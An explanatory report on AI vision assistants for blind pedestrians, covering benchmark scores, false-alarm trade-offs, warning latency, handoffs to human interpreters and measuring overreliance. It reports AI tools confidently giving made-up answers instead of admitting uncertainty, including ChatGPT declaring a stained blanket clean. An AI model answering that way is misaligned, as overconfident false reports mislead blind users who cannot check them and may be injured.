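GPT-5 has several successors, and a newer test covers two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EGOPASS-BENCH*, used 284 short clips filmed with camera glasses in everyday walking scenes. In its hardest task, a model must name every object that could affect the wearer's path within about two seconds, with no hint about what to look for. The score for each clip subtracts false reports:

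score = (correct reports − false reports) / number of relevant objects

If a scene has two relevant objects and the model reports both of them plus a harmless parked car, it scores (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Scores can't go below zero. If nothing is relevant, the model scores 1 for reporting nothing and 0 otherwise.

GPT-6 Astra scored 55.7%, the highest of any model, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.6%, while two people averaged 79.5%. A system that never reported anything would score 36.8%, because 211 of the 574 questions had no relevant object. GPT-6 Astra named an object in about 30% of those questions. It also missed about 35% of the relevant objects, but the two people missed a quarter of them, which suggests that some were debatable.

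Recognising movement was less of a problem than judging how it affected the wearer's path. On 394 questions about the same objects, GPT-6 Astra was right about their motion 91% of the time, but right about their effect on the path only 67% of the time. When a pedestrian in one clip came closer but stepped aside to let the wearer through, six of eight models said the pedestrian now needed more attention. An assistant that made this mistake on a busy street would warn about nearly everyone walking towards the user.

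The models did worse when fixtures or plants narrowed the wearer's path than when something crossed it, though a blind walker may most need to hear about the narrowed path. GPT-6 Astra scored only about 30% on narrowed paths, compared with about 60% on crossings. On 72 questions where the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient, nine of the 14 model set-ups got none right, and the best got eight. The people wearing the glasses weren't described as blind, so footage from a blind user's phone could be harder still.

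### Rare hazards and false alarms

An accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose a user walks for just under three hours, or 1,000 ten-second stretches, and ten of those stretches contain a hazard, a base rate of 1%. A hit is a hazard that the assistant reports. The table compares a low threshold with a high one.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
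| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Hazards reported, of 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Hazards missed, of 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| False alarms, in 990 safe stretches | 49.5 | about 5 |
| Alerts that are real | 16%, or about one in six | 62%, or about six in ten |
| Average time between alerts | just under 3 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| Silent stretches that contain a hazard | about 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 500 |

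False alarms outnumber hits because the 5% false alarm rate applies to 990 safe stretches, while the 95% hit rate applies to only ten dangerous ones. The same detector's alerts would be much more reliable where hazards are more common. If 100 of the 1,000 stretches contained a hazard, the low threshold would give 95 hits and 45 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. A trial on an obstacle course will therefore make an assistant's alerts look more reliable than they are on an ordinary pavement.

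The last row is easy to misread. Silence is nearly always correct at either threshold, but silence from a phone that is switched off would also be correct in 99% of stretches. A user may walk safely for weeks with a device that detects very little and come to trust its silence.

On these figures, the low threshold prevents 1.5 more misses than the high one and adds about 45 false alarms. It is worth using if a miss does more than about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is clearly true of a platform edge, but perhaps not of a hedge that brushes the user's sleeve. This comparison assumes that the user responds to every alert. If she responds to all the alerts at the high threshold but to fewer than 84% at the low one, the low threshold protects her from fewer hazards.

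### Acting on alerts and acting on silence

Research on alarms in cockpits and control rooms gives some idea of how people respond to false alarms. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguished two responses, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action while there is no alert. In these terms, a walker who stops when her phone beeps is complying, and one who stops sweeping her cane because the phone is quiet is relying on it.

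Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms weaken only the first response and misses only the second. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a target centred on a screen while checking a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no help with the gauge. The others heard spoken alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Over 80 trials, 40 of them with a real failure, the aid prone to false alarms gave 40 correct alerts and 32 false ones. The aid prone to misses gave 8 correct alerts and missed 32 failures.

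Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse on the joystick task during trials when the aid was silent, so the false alarms had reduced their trust in silence too. Misses affected only how students responded to silence. Students with the miss-prone aid responded quickly to every real alert, but they kept watching the gauge and caught about 95% of the failures the aid missed.

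Eye tracking supports this result. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens and colleagues had people fly simulated drones with similar aids. Frequent false alarms drew their eyes to the instruments the aid was monitoring and away from their other tasks.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. A maker shouldn't apply that conclusion directly to a walking assistant. The students were sighted and could check the gauge at any time, and a missed failure lowered their performance and lost them a bonus. A blind user can't look at the floor, and if her cane doesn't find a step the assistant missed, she may fall. The base rates also differ greatly. More than half the alerts from the aid prone to false alarms were real, about the same share as at the high threshold in the table. At the low threshold, where only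 one in six is real, users would probably lose patience much faster.

The finding about hesitation is more likely to apply to walking. If a walker also took an extra 1.3 seconds to respond to a real warning, she would cover another metre and a half. She could check the warning by stopping and sweeping her cane, which is safe on a pavement and takes little time. The students who knew the aid missed failures kept watching the gauge for that reason. The maker should likewise tell users plainly that the assistant misses hazards, and roughly how many, so that they keep sweeping when it gives no warning.

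### Alerts graded by likelihood

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed grading alarms by likelihood instead of choosing a single threshold. Such an alarm has two or more levels, so it can give a mild warning of a possible problem and a strong warning of a probable one. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared one, two and three levels of alert in a simulated chemical plant. The 44 students did sums while deciding whether to repair containers that the system had flagged. They couldn't check the containers themselves, so their position was closer to a blind walker's than that of the students with the gauge. The system flagged 68 of 100 containers, and 30% of all containers were faulty.

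| System | Alert | Share that were real | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with the graded systems made fewer wrong decisions than students with a single alarm, almost entirely because they made fewer needless repairs. They missed about as many faulty containers. Students with three levels largely ignored the yellow warnings, and Wiczorek and colleagues suggest they may have treated yellow as if it meant normal.

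Suppose a walking assistant applies both thresholds from the earlier example to the same detector, giving a strong alert above the high one and a soft alert between the two. Over the walk, it would give about 13 strong alerts, eight of them for real hazards. It would also give about 46 soft alerts, but only one or two of these, or about 3%, would be for real hazards. That rate is far below the 18% at which the students stopped responding. Most users would soon ignore the soft alerts, so they would miss nearly as many hazards as with strong alerts alone, and they would be interrupted about 46 more times.

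Other evidence supports this. In four experiments on a display that warned pilots of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that a higher false alarm rate made people worse at their other tasks. Grading the alerts didn't make up for the harm from a lower threshold. However, none of these experiments tested walking or included blind people, and a soft alert might work better if it called for a very easy response, such as one extra sweep of the cane.

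A maker can do more by changing when the assistant gives alerts. It could use the low threshold on a railway platform, where an edge is always near, and the high one on a familiar pavement. It could also let users turn off alerts for objects that the cane will find, while keeping alerts for signs and branches at head height. The participants who asked ChatGPT only about things beyond the cane's reach had already divided the work between cane and assistant in this way. Both changes reduce false alarms without raising the threshold for the hazards that matter most.

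### How far a user walks during a delay

A user walking at 1.2 metres a second covers 3.6 metres during a three-second delay, and the model's processing time is only part of that delay. Suppose the three seconds are made up as follows: 0.5 seconds for the phone to capture a usable frame, 1 second for the model to process it, 0.7 seconds to say "stairs", and 0.8 seconds for the user to react and stop. If the camera first shows the stairs from five metres away, she stops 1.4 metres from the top step. If the assistant hedged for three seconds before saying "stairs", she would walk past the edge before she could stop.

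Large models can be much slower than that. When Liu and colleagues gave open models 32 frames of video on a single server-grade processor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond and InternVL3.5 took about 15.5. A walker would cover 5.5 metres while waiting for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 18.6 metres while waiting for InternVL3.5. They also developed a faster way to decide when to warn, which processes a whole video at once and reads the model's probability of a warning at each frame. This cut the processing time for a 53-second clip from 345 seconds to 77, still longer than the clip itself.

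At this pace, the user walks 2.4 metres within EGOPASS-BENCH's two-second horizon, so a system with a three-second delay would warn too late about many of the objects in that test. It would have to predict further ahead, probably less accurately. Moving hazards leave even less time. If a cyclist rides towards the user at 5 metres a second, the gap closes by nearly 19 metres in three seconds.

Delay also makes distances wrong. A barrier "five steps ahead" in the picture is about three and a half metres away, and the user may have reached it by the time she has heard the message and reacted. The assistant should use the phone's motion sensors to estimate her speed and subtract the distance she will cover before she hears the number. If too little distance is left for a number to be useful, the assistant should only name the hazard.

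A fixed warning distance won't suit everyone. *Enhanced Accessibility for Mobile Indoor Navigation* (2026) cites research in which blind users' response times to directions depended on their walking speed and personal style. A maker could set the warning by time instead of distance, and measure in practice walks how long each user takes to stop. Warning everyone much earlier isn't a good solution, because a user who hears about stairs 20 metres too soon may find level ground, decide the warning was a false alarm and speed up again.

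A sensible design uses a small, fast detector on the phone to give the first alert and a larger model to describe the hazard afterwards. The user can slow down while the larger model is still working. If the larger model's result contradicts the alert, the assistant has to say so, for example "No stairs, just a dark stripe", or the user will wonder why it beeped.

### Tones, vibration and the sound of traffic

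The first alert can be a tone or a vibration instead of speech. Either is quicker than a spoken warning, which can cover the sound of a quiet car, but neither can easily convey whether the hazard is a step or a bicycle. Bone-conduction and open-ear headphones let in outside sounds, but a voice in the headphones still competes with those sounds for the user's attention. Earlier studies reviewed in *Enhanced Accessibility for Mobile Indoor Navigation* lean towards speech, but no type of signal is clearly better than the others.

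Some systems use both sound and touch. *StreetNav* (2023) uses street cameras to guide blind pedestrians. The phone vibrates gently while the user is heading within 50 degrees of the right direction and beeps when she veers further off. Its designers chose this wide tolerance so that beeps wouldn't overwhelm her. Scimex's *Wearable AI system helps blind people navigate* describes a system that sends sound through bone-conduction headphones and vibrations through soft bands on both wrists, so the user can feel which way to go. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the system's developers tested it with robots and with blind and partially sighted people, in virtual and real settings.

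The best recent evidence for beeps comes from Mobilio, an app that Raymond Liu and Patrick Slade of Harvard University presented in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in August 2026. The user wears a phone on the chest, carries a cane and hears beeps through open-ear headphones. The beeps seem to come from the direction she should go. The app measures how accurately she follows them and adjusts their pattern and pitch to suit her. It runs entirely on the phone, using the camera, satellite positioning, motion sensors and, if the phone has one, a laser depth sensor. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* reports that Liu trained the app's vision model on pictures taken from a pedestrian's viewpoint, because models trained on pictures taken from cars often misread pavements.

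Nine blind and five visually impaired people compared Mobilio and a cane with Google Maps and a cane. The journal's press release, *AI smartphone app helps people with blindness navigate outdoors* (2026), gives the main results:

| Test | Mobilio compared with Google Maps |
|---|---|
| Outdoor path: time | 13% shorter |
| Outdoor path: spoken corrections needed | 72% fewer |
| Obstacle course: contacts with surroundings | 41% fewer |
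| Obstacle course: time | 17% longer |

The fall in contacts is encouraging, but some of it may be because people walked more slowly and had more time to find things with a cane. Google Maps also doesn't warn of obstacles, so the comparison can't show whether Mobilio is better than a simpler obstacle-warning system. For many users, fewer collisions would be worth an extra 17% of walking time. Harvard's own account mentions the fall in contacts but not the longer walking time.

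These figures also don't show how often a beep steered someone the wrong way. A beep that means "go left" sounds the same whether the app's confidence in left over right is high or low. Liu and Slade acknowledge that Mobilio needs testing in more places, in different weather and over longer use.

An assistant could instead use sound for observations, beeping on the side where the hazard is. But then a beep on the left would mean the opposite of what it means in Mobilio, and a user who switched between the two apps could walk into the obstacle. A maker should choose one meaning, teach it before the first walk, and check that users still remember it after a few weeks without practice.

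### When the camera is blocked or the system stops

If a sleeve covers the lens, the warnings stop, and the user has no reason to notice. VIABench also tests whether models warn about problems with the camera itself. On blocked cameras, GPT-5 scored 25.7, GPT-4o 24.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.1, compared with scores between 42.9 and 63.6 on other abnormal pictures. Makers shouldn't rely on the language model for this when a quick image quality check on the phone can catch a covered lens. The software should also check that each frame is new, because a frozen picture of an empty pavement looks safe.

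If the phone's battery dies, it can't announce the failure. The solution is a regular signal that stops when something goes wrong, such as a light pulse on the wrist that doesn't hold the cane. If the pulse comes every two seconds, the user walks about 2.4 metres before the next one is due. At ten-second intervals she would walk 12 metres, which is too far near a platform edge. Nobody has tested the following set of signals with blind walkers, but it would separate the different kinds of silence:

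| What the user notices | What it means |
|---|---|
| A light pulse every two seconds | The app is running and getting usable pictures |
| A sharp tone from one side, then one or two words | The assistant has detected a hazard on that side |
| The pulse stops and the assistant says "Camera blocked" | The app works but can't see |
| The pulse stops without a message | The app, the phone or the wristband has failed |

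The app should send the pulse only after it has finished analysing a recent frame. If a separate timer sent it, the pulse could continue after the vision software had crashed. The pulse should also stop when the picture is too poor to detect a step, as in thick fog or darkness, and the assistant should say why.

The main danger is that users will come to take the pulse to mean that the path is clear. It means only that the assistant is looking for hazards, and at the high threshold in the earlier example, the assistant still misses two in ten. Training can explain this, but after a few uneventful weeks users may start to trust the pulse anyway. In a supervised trial, a maker could switch the pulse off without notice and measure how far people walk before they react. In the same trial, it could keep the pulse on as people approach a harmless obstacle that the assistant deliberately doesn't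 report, and check whether they are still sweeping their canes.

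## Passing a question to a human assistant

A user who has stopped because of a warning, or because the assistant couldn't read the scene, can ask a sighted person to look through her camera. AI tools don't reliably suggest this. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) studied blind people who used AI tools for help assembling, operating and troubleshooting products. In 64% of responses, the tools confidently gave made-up information instead of expressing uncertainty or suggesting human help.

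Human help is slow, though. Be My Eyes says in *Call a sighted volunteer* that connecting may take 15 to 30 seconds, and it tells volunteers that most calls last one to five minutes. Most transfers would therefore take between about 75 seconds and five and a half minutes, which is far too long for a moving hazard. In *Sighted by Default*, 10 of 15 participants said that delays in a changing scene risk failure or injury, and one wanted obstacle warnings precise "to half a second".

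The assistant should offer to connect the user with a human assistant when the answer matters, another picture has failed or probably would, and the user can safely stand still for several minutes. It can decide whether to offer by weighing harms the same way it does when deciding whether to decline a question. The human assistant must also be allowed to answer the question, so a vision assistant that won't judge a gap in traffic shouldn't suggest a Be My Eyes volunteer, who isn't allowed to help with crossings either.

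### What a person does with the same camera

In *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) compared an AI and a human helper on one household task. A blind Danish woman, whom they call Laura, had spilled liquid on her bed and wanted to find the stain on her blanket. She first tried ChatGPT's voice mode, which told her the blanket looked clean and "you're good to go". Laura moved the phone, pushed clothes aside and asked again. She went through this cycle four times, and ChatGPT never asked for a better view.

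She then called a Be My Eyes volunteer, who also said at first that she could see the blanket but no stain. But the volunteer kept looking, and asked Laura to back up, touch the camera, and put her hand on the blanket directly beneath it so that they both knew where the phone was pointing. When Laura moved her hand to the right, the volunteer spotted the stain.

The volunteer's first answer was no better than ChatGPT's, so a person's "I don't see any stairs" after one glance deserves little more trust than a model's. The volunteer did better by directing the search. Some of that advantage may be gone, since Guided Vision now asks users to move the camera. The comparison also covers only one woman and one stain, and the volunteer had the benefit of going second.

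Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 Be My AI users, eight of whom turned to people for help when they had trouble aiming the camera. One recalled a human helper telling her to turn on the lights. She thought the AI would only have said "dark room".

### What interpreters find hard

For *Conversations for Vision*, Lee, Reddie and colleagues (2018) interviewed four Aira interpreters and eight users, all of them students. The interpreters' biggest difficulty was giving directions and describing a changing scene at the same time. One said he needed some users to slow down because they walked faster than he could describe things. Another described objects further ahead to make up for the delay.

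The interpreters had maps and the user's location, but they could see only what the camera showed. One interpreter found airports hard because "maps don't make sense" when you aren't there. Another had a tense call with a man who expected him to know a street he had never walked down, and the interpreter had to ask for time to get his bearings.

*Feasibility of Interactive 3D Map for Remote Sighted Assistance* (2022) found that three-dimensional maps helped interpreters, all of them untrained, work out where the user was and which way the user was facing. Five participants had trouble with delay, and three of them coped by matching the map to the live picture. Delay matters less if the user stands still during the call, but the interpreter still has a narrow view of an unfamiliar place.

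Be My Eyes tells volunteers they can say "I'm not sure" or ask the caller to adjust the camera, because "Honesty is always better than a guess". This is good advice, but it doesn't show how often volunteers follow it. Laura's volunteer expressed her doubt mostly through requests, such as asking where Laura could feel the stain "so I can see".

None of these studies reports a measured error rate for human interpreters on travel questions, and neither Be My Eyes nor Aira gives one in its descriptions of its service. The users Lee and colleagues interviewed mentioned very few failures, but Aira had helped recruit them, and a blind user may never learn that an interpreter missed something. The closest figure is the 91.9% that students scored on EgoBlind's safety questions, but they were watching recordings and couldn't ask for another view.

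The maker of a vision assistant could measure interpreters' errors by staging calls from places with known layouts, some with stairs and some without. It should test the model on the same places. Even if interpreters made no mistakes in 300 calls, their true error rate could plausibly be 1%.

### Volunteers and trained professionals

| | Be My Eyes volunteers | Aira interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Online tips and tutorials | Full training, including navigation |
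| Waiting time | Often 15 to 30 seconds | "Short", with no figure |
| Cost to the user | Free, without limit | From about $26 a month for 20 minutes, plus some free calls |
| Hours | Day and night, all year | Day and night, all year |
| Privacy | Caller and volunteer are anonymous to each other; the company records calls | Interpreters can see a user's profile and location; users can opt in to sharing recordings with AI companies |

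Be My Eyes has over 10 million volunteers for just over 1 million users (Be My Eyes, 2026). Connecting a call still takes time, because the app notifies a batch of volunteers, waits for someone to answer, and tries another batch if nobody does. Be My Eyes' *Calling a volunteer FAQ* advises users to hang up and try again if they haven't got through within a minute. Aira promises short waits, but when paid calls approach its capacity, it suspends the free minutes it gives users for sharing recordings.

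A three-minute question to Aira about a staircase costs about $4 on its smallest plan. Aira's *Plans and Prices for Individuals* lists that plan at $26 a month for 15 minutes, after a contribution from Aira that lowers the retail price from $65. Aira has since added at least 10% to the minutes in each plan, rounded up to the next five, which makes 20 minutes at $1.30 each. It kept prices unchanged in 2025 and said it had no plans to raise them in 2026. Extra minutes cost $4 each in Aira's *Introducing the 2023 Retail Plans*, so the same call would cost $12 at that rate. New York's transit authority, the MTA, tells subway riders that they can use Aira for free for short tasks anywhere in the city.

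Neither service is fully private. Be My Eyes' terms let the company record calls and give it a permanent licence to use them, including commercially. Volunteers must keep what they see confidential, but some have posted videos of calls online. Be My Eyes' *Respect, Trust, and Scale* (2026) puts this at fewer than 0.002% of calls, or 30 in 1.5 million. The true number could be higher, because most of these volunteers filmed with a separate device, which the app can't detect. Users can instead call a trusted group, such as friends or family. With Meta's smart glasses, they can start that call by voice, which leaves a hand free for the cane.

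Aira's *Your Build AI Questions—Answered* describes an optional programme that shares call recordings with AI developers. The programme excludes recordings that contain personal information and calls paid for by employers, schools or shops. Participants get 10 free minutes that renew every 30 minutes, so users who can least afford calls have the strongest reason to give up some privacy.

Volunteers are a doubtful choice for travel questions. Be My Eyes tells them to expect requests for help with "navigating a physical space", but under its terms the service isn't a mobility aid. The orientation and mobility specialists from Guide Dogs NSW/ACT who take calls through the app know how blind people travel, but they can't see whether a caller has a cane, and they won't guide anyone to an unknown place out of sight. If an emergency cuts off the call, they can't reconnect or send help, because callers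 are anonymous.

### How Aira separates navigation from description

In June 2024, Aira expanded its navigation training, which interpreters now complete at the end of their preparation. Aira defines navigation as getting round obstacles in real time, planning routes with complex decisions such as crossings, or moving between places in unfamiliar or crowded surroundings. Looking for a toilet in a large airport or shopping in a supermarket counts as navigation, but asking whether a toilet is visible in a restaurant or whether an item is on the shelf in front of you doesn't.

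Interpreters who haven't finished the navigation training can take calls that don't involve navigation. A user can tag a call as navigation before it starts, so these interpreters know not to answer it. If the user needs navigation help during a call, the interpreter can transfer them to a trained colleague. If the user prefers to stay, the interpreter must explain that they can describe the surroundings in detail but aren't trained to give directions or help the user avoid objects.

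An AI assistant could state its own limits just as specifically. It should also tag calls by what the user will do next. A user who asks "Are there stairs at the end?" is requesting a description, but she will probably start walking once she hears the answer. If the assistant tags the call as navigation from the start, she won't have to wait for a second interpreter halfway down the passage.

### The order of a transfer

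Nobody has tested the following procedure with blind travellers, but it puts the user's safety before the call:

1. The assistant asks her to stop and, if she is in the way, to return to a safe spot that she has already checked with her cane. It shouldn't send her across floor it can't see.
2. It explains what it couldn't determine, so that she can decide whether she needs the answer.
3. It says who it can call, how long the wait may be and whether the call will cost anything. She accepts or declines.
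4. It plays a ringing sound while connecting. Once someone answers, it stops talking, because two voices would compete for her attention.
5. It passes on the picture, her question and the point it couldn't settle.
6. If nobody answers within a minute, it ends the attempt, says so and gives her the remaining options.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to AI systems that carry out tasks, recommends passing on the user's original request word for word, what the system has tried, why it is asking for help, and enough information to resume afterwards. It also recommends suggesting what the person should do next, clearly labelled as a suggestion. A vision assistant could suggest where to look, but it should probably hold back its guess at the answer until the interpreter has looked, because someone who first reads "probably a mat" may see a mat even if it is something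 else.

Some services can't receive all of this. A Be My Eyes volunteer gets only the information the caller chooses to share, so the assistant would have to give the user a short summary to pass on. Switching apps during a call is also risky, because the volunteer's screen goes black if the user leaves Be My Eyes to return to her assistant. Aira links its AI more closely to its staff. Its *In Case You Missed It Free Access AI Open to All Explorers* describes a free feature, Aira Verify, which lets an interpreter read the user's conversation with the AI and check its answer.

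### Automatic transfer, an offer or a button

Xie and colleagues propose that an AI model should learn when to pass a question to a person. They apply this to questions about people's age, gender and appearance, which Be My AI sometimes got wrong. The model would send these questions to a human interpreter instead of refusing them. With an automatic transfer, the user doesn't have to recognise a doubtful answer.

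Starting a live call with a human assistant before the user agrees would show a stranger her surroundings, which might include a letter, a child or a changing room. The call could also use up minutes she was saving for the journey home, or distract her with conversation when she needs to listen for traffic.

Calling a person can also affect a user's independence, but it doesn't necessarily reduce it. Lee and colleagues found that some users chose to call Aira when they were out with friends or family so that they didn't have to ask their companions for help. An automatic call takes away the choice of whom to ask and when, even if the person who answers is helpful.

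A button for reaching a human lets the user decide when to switch. OpenAI reported in 2023 that Be My AI users could leave the AI session and connect to a volunteer immediately, and Aira Verify also leaves the choice to the user. But a user will press the button only if she suspects a problem, and a confident false answer gives her no reason to. An offer to transfer the question helps when the assistant detects that its answer is uncertain, but neither an offer nor an automatic transfer helps when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

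The best default is therefore for the assistant to offer to call a human assistant when it is unsure, and to provide a call button that always works. If the user declines, the assistant shouldn't repeat the offer at the same spot unless something changes. Users who want automatic calls could authorise them in advance, for example to a trusted group and only when they are travelling.

Xie and colleagues also suggest that users forward a doubtful AI description to a person, who could probably check it faster than write a new one. This makes sense when the AI may have misread a label. But checking a claim that there are no stairs takes as long as looking for stairs, because the person still has to search the whole floor.

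### A passage that may end in stairs

A blind woman with a cane leaves a train at an unfamiliar station. She stops in a passage, points her phone ahead and asks, "Does this passage end in stairs?" The far end is dim, with a dark band across the floor. The assistant samples ten answers, and six describe stairs going down while four describe a mat. It asks her to raise the phone, but the answers to the second picture are just as divided. Walking closer would improve the view but take her towards a possible drop.

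The assistant says, "I can't tell if there are stairs at the end, it's too dark. Stay by the wall. I can call an Aira interpreter, using your plan minutes. Shall I?" She agrees, and it tags the call as navigation. If the maker has arranged this with Aira, the interpreter receives:

| Item | What the interpreter receives |
|---|---|
| Question | "Does this passage end in stairs?" |
| Pictures | Both photos, with the time of each, followed by live video |
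| Already tried | A second view with the phone held higher |
| Unsettled | Whether the dark band is the top of a staircase or something flat |
| User's situation | Standing by the left wall with a cane, planning to walk on |
| Model's guess | "Stairs down", hidden until the interpreter has looked |

The interpreter has the same dim picture, so she asks the woman to turn the phone slowly to the right. A handrail comes into view, sloping downwards at the far end. The interpreter tells her about the handrail and says there are probably stairs going down, but that she can't see the first step. This is much more useful than "stairs in front". One of Xie's participants complained that this phrase left out the distance, the direction and whether there was a railing. The woman can now approach slowly and find the edge with her cane.

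If the interpreter had said only "I don't see any stairs", the woman should have asked whether the floor was visible all the way to the end. If it wasn't, the interpreter would have known no more than the assistant did.

If nobody answers within a minute, the assistant says, "Nobody has answered. I still can't tell, and there may be stairs." She can try again, call a volunteer for a description, ask a passer-by or station staff, turn back, or continue with her cane as if there were stairs. The assistant still shouldn't guess "probably stairs" or "probably a mat", because it has no more information than it had before the call. It should also check for a signal before offering a call, since an underground passage may not have one.

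## Measuring whether users rely on the assistant too much

An honest message protects a blind traveller only if she acts on it sensibly. It doesn't help if she hears "I can't see the floor, there could be steps" and walks on without sweeping her cane, or if she ignores a correct warning because last week's were wrong. Developers can learn how often each happens only by watching what users do, both when the assistant is right and when it is wrong.

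### Trust and reliance

The main ideas come from research on cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided people's failures with automation into misuse (overreliance) and disuse (underreliance). They linked misuse to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse mainly to false alarms. They called it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects people's performance. Releasing an obstacle warner without checking whether users keep sweeping their canes would be an example.

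Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude that another person or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as stepping forward after hearing "clear floor". Alarm researchers use the word more narrowly. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, effort, perceived risk and self-confidence. A traveller at a silent crossing may distrust the assistant but follow it anyway because she has no other information.

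Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. These cases show people relying too much or too little on automation, but they don't prove that trust was the cause. The experiments in their review are better evidence. In one, a model of how trust changes over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance.

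In their account, well-judged trust matches what the system can do, changes when the system's performance changes, and is specific to a function and a moment. A user with this kind of trust might rely on a vision assistant to find a door but not to read a signal, and rely on it less after dark.

People can also stop checking a system because they are busy. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of this complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. A blind traveller always has competing tasks, such as handling a cane, listening to traffic, walking in a straight line and remembering the route. A test in which she sits and judges one message at a time will therefore probably underestimate her complacency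 on the street.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If an assistant is right about doors 999 times in 1,000, a user who confirms every answer by hand is wasting effort. Skipping the check becomes overreliance when the harm from a missed error would far outweigh the effort of checking. That is clearly true at the top of a staircase, where a sweep of the cane takes about a second.

### Why a questionnaire can't show overreliance

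A trust rating alone can't show whether someone relies on an assistant too much, because it doesn't measure how often the assistant is wrong. A trust score of six out of seven is reasonable if the assistant misses one staircase in 10,000, but dangerous if it misses one in ten. Users also can't report mistakes they never noticed, so trust ratings in the two-week diary study couldn't replace a check of the answers.

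Self-ratings of reliance are a weak guide even to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their ratings explained only 18% of the variation. Lee and See cite a result in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. A maker who used that questionnaire to identify careless users would therefore have picked the people who detected more failures.

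Users' preferences also can't show whether they rely on an assistant too much. All eight blind and low-vision people who tried *StreetNav*, the system that uses street cameras, preferred it to a satellite-based app. Their preference made sense, because StreetNav brought them 2.9 times closer to their destinations on average. But in a separate technical test, the software failed to detect 1% of pedestrians at 5 metres from the camera and 74% at 40 metres. The participants' preference can't show whether they would notice when the system lost track of them.

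*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance objectively. It concluded that feelings such as trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

Asking people questions is still useful for learning why they behaved as they did. One participant in the experiment on explanations wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Sakib and colleagues interviewed a woman who would double-check what an AI model told her about medicine, but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. So a test that uses drinks cans may not show how people behave when an error could hurt them.

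### Counting the errors that users miss

Researchers measure reliance directly by giving people messages, some of them deliberately wrong, and recording which ones they follow. The share of wrong messages that people follow measures overreliance, and the share of correct messages that they reject measures underreliance. The inserted errors should resemble the model's real ones and come at unpredictable moments. Participants would easily catch absurd errors, which would make the assistant look safer than it is.

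Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, came close to this with 12 people, three totally blind, five with some light perception and four legally blind. They used a recogniser's real mistakes instead of inserting errors. At home, each participant picked up one of 15 grocery items, photographed it with an app and heard a label such as "diet coke". They then judged whether the label was right and how certain they were. If the app's confidence was too low, it said "Don't know" and the participant took another photo.

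Each participant completed 30 trials, and the app was right in 76% of them. On average, participants found only 49% of the app's errors and wrongly rejected less than one of about 23 correct labels. They were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong label, compared with 90% where they accepted a correct one, so their certainty was almost no help in detecting missed errors.

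Participants also misjudged how well they were doing. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify, yet participants found 51% of the errors the first time they went through the 15 items and 46% the second time, a difference that could easily be chance. They decided faster the second time, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8. In the interviews, participants described 20 cases of one person regularly using one app. In nine of these, the person never verified the output, and in six, the person said they had never encountered a mistake.

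The results apply only partly to travel. Participants could feel and shake the items, so they could tell runny chicken broth from diced tomatoes. Cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke were harder to tell apart because they feel the same, and it is even harder to tell a red signal from a green one. Participants also knew they were supposed to look for errors, which most people aren't doing when they walk to a shop. Both differences suggest that users would miss more than half of an assistant's errors on the street, although the higher stakes there might make them more careful.

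### When fewer right decisions are better

Developers can compare two versions of an assistant by counting how often users follow wrong messages and how often they reject correct ones. In an invented example, participants hear 100 messages, 80 correct and 20 wrong, first in plain wording and then in hedged wording. Following a wrong message adds 10 penalty points, and rejecting a correct one adds 1.

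| | Plain wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages followed, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
| Correct messages rejected, of 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 (25%) |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 72 + 8 = 80 | 60 + 14 = 74 |
| Total cost | 12 × 10 + 8 = 128 | 6 × 10 + 20 = 80 |

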